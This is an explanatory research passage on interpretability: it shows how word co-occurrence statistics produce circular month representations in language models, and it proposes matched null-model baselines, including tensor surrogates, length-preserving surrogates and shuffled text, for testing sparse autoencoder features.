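Some structure in activations follows from the statistics of the training text. For example, language models place the twelve months on a circle and historical years along a curved line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from how often words occur near each other.

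Their theory concerns word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from such counts. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together. The embeddings encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that is approximately

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

For a pair of months, this quantity depends mainly on how far apart they are. June and July occur together more often than their individual frequencies imply, and so do December and January, to a similar degree. When a matrix's entries depend only on separation, its eigenvectors are waves, as in the analysis of phantom oscillations. The calculation is exact here because the year wraps around. The slowest waves are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle a year, so the first two coordinates of the months form a circle. Faster waves have less variance. If the association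 between months falls by a factor of $e$ for every three months of separation, the yearly pair has about three times the variance of the half-yearly pair.

Representations of years form an open curve because years do not wrap around. Plotting the curve's coordinates against each other gives Lissajous figures, much like those of a random walk. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a large language model.

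The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right circular order after all co-occurrences between months were removed from the matrix. (This test left out May, which has other meanings.) Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach", which goes with August, and they fix the position of each month indirectly. The eigenvalue for seasonality grows with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes it. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months rebuilt the circle, but adding the numbers "one" to "seventeen" did not.

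A model based on word counts has the same circle, so finding it in a large language model is no evidence of a special mechanism for calendars. But the circle still reflects what the network learned in training. Any set of centred vectors of equal length would have the same fixed mean cosine, whereas the circle depends on the text, and nothing in a network with random embeddings would place June next to July. The simple statistics of the text explain how training produces the circle.

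Explaining where a structure comes from also doesn't show how the network uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use circular representations for cyclic addition, such as finding the month five months after November, and curved ones to decide where to break a line. If those studies are right, the circle is both predictable from word counts and part of the computation. Researchers can test whether it is part of the computation by intervening on the activations, but not by using a null model.

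### A matched control for sparse autoencoders

Elsayed and Cunningham's tensor method can provide a similar baseline for SAEs. The design below is based on their published method, but it is not a reported experiment.

1. Run the trained network on many prompts of equal length and store one layer's activations as a tensor of positions × units × prompts. Positions replace times, units replace neurons and prompts replace conditions.
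2. Subtract the average activation vector at each position. If one component dominates, set it aside, as Delisle and Tan do.
3. Fit the tensor maximum entropy distribution and draw surrogate tensors.
4. Train the same type of SAE on the real activations and on the surrogates, with equal dictionary sizes, sparsity and numbers of tokens, and with several seeds for each.
5. Compare sparsity, reconstruction and the recurrence of latents across seeds.

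The fit is manageable because a tensor with 64 positions, 768 units and 2,000 prompts has 98 million entries but only 2,832 multipliers. Each tensor holds only 128,000 tokens, though, so a training run of 50 million tokens would need about 390 of them. If the surrogates do not have to preserve similarities between prompts, a single fit with 832 multipliers can generate any number of prompts.

Although an SAE processes each activation vector separately, differences in activation size across positions and prompts matter as well as the covariance between units. The full tensor surrogates preserve these differences on average, but a single Gaussian for all tokens would not.

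Reconstruction has to be judged at a fixed sparsity, because an SAE can reconstruct unstructured data fairly well. Suppose the activations are a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, and the dictionary has four directions at right angles or opposite to one another, with one active at a time. No point is more than 45° from its nearest direction, and the SAE explains

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \approx 82\%$$

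of the variance. If the data really lay along those four directions, it would explain 100%. Only the remaining 18 points depend on sparse structure. Researchers could report the same comparison as the number of active latents needed to reach a given reconstruction error.

How often latents recur across seeds should separate real from surrogate activations more clearly. In the round cloud, any rotation of the dictionary works equally well, so different seeds will generally find different directions. In Gaussian surrogates with many dimensions, the dictionary can likewise be rotated among components of similar variance, and every seed would find the same direction only if one component had much more variance than the others. If latents trained on matched surrogates recurred far less often than those trained on real activations, the real activations would have preferred directions that their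 covariance does not determine.

A more demanding version treats every token in its context as a separate condition and also preserves the similarities between tokens. Such surrogates would tend to keep the circle of months, and a language model could still try to describe their latents, since each vector would belong to a known word. But this null comes close to including the effect being tested. A surrogate that matched every similarity exactly would be a rotated copy of the real activations, and an SAE trained on it could find the same latents in rotated form. Tensor maximum entropy surrogates match the similarities only on average, so the results could still differ somewhat.

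### Heavy tails

Gaussian surrogates lack the heavy tails of real activations. In the data that Picozzi used to train SAEs, the longest activation vector was about 15 times as long as the median. The longest of a million Gaussian vectors would be only about 7 times the median length even if all the variance lay on one component, and the lengths would vary much less if the variance were spread over many components. A positive result therefore shows only that the activations have some structure beyond the covariance that an SAE can exploit, and a few very long vectors might be enough to produce it.

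An intermediate null can preserve the lengths too. Rescale the real activations so that every direction has variance 1, and record the length $s$ of each rescaled vector. Then generate

$$a' = \mu + s\,\Sigma^{1/2}u,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations, $u$ is a random direction of unit length, and $s$ comes from a randomly chosen real vector. These surrogates have the same mean and covariance on average and the same distribution of rescaled lengths, but no other preferred directions. If an SAE does better on the real activations than on these, the explanation must lie in the directions of the vectors and not merely in their sizes.

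Even that result would not show that the network learned the structure. A network with random weights passes on the sparseness of its input, so it would probably exceed its own matched surrogates too. The test needs to compare the trained network's excess over its surrogates with the random network's excess over its own.

### Surrogate text

Another option is to randomise the text and keep the trained network unchanged. Shuffling the words preserves their frequencies but removes their order. Montemurro and Degli Esposti (2025), in *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences*, developed a surrogate that also preserves long-range correlation. They number the words by frequency rank, generate long-range correlated random noise, and map the noise onto the ranks so that every word occurs as often as in the original text. They tune the noise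 until the sequence of ranks has the same long-range correlation as the original.

In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) used both kinds of surrogate on 28 literary and scientific texts. They replaced each word with a fixed embedding and followed the text along its first 20 principal components. Both surrogates only rearrange the words, so they keep the covariance of the embeddings exactly. They measured burstiness, which is how unevenly a text returns to the extreme 5% of a component. The real text was burstier than both surrogates on every component of every text, so neither the covariance nor the long-range correlation of word frequencies explains how topics cluster.

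Researchers could run a trained network on text with its words shuffled, train an SAE on the resulting activations and compare its latents with those from real text. A latent for the word "papers" should still appear, but one that is active on "development" only in passages about economics should not, because it depends on the surrounding words. Unlike with fixed embeddings, shuffling would change the covariance of the activations, since later layers combine information from the context. The shuffled text would also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so some differences might reflect the network's response to disordered text rather than the loss of a particular meaning. Shuffling whole sentences would reduce that problem, because it keeps grammar and local context and removes only the links between sentences.
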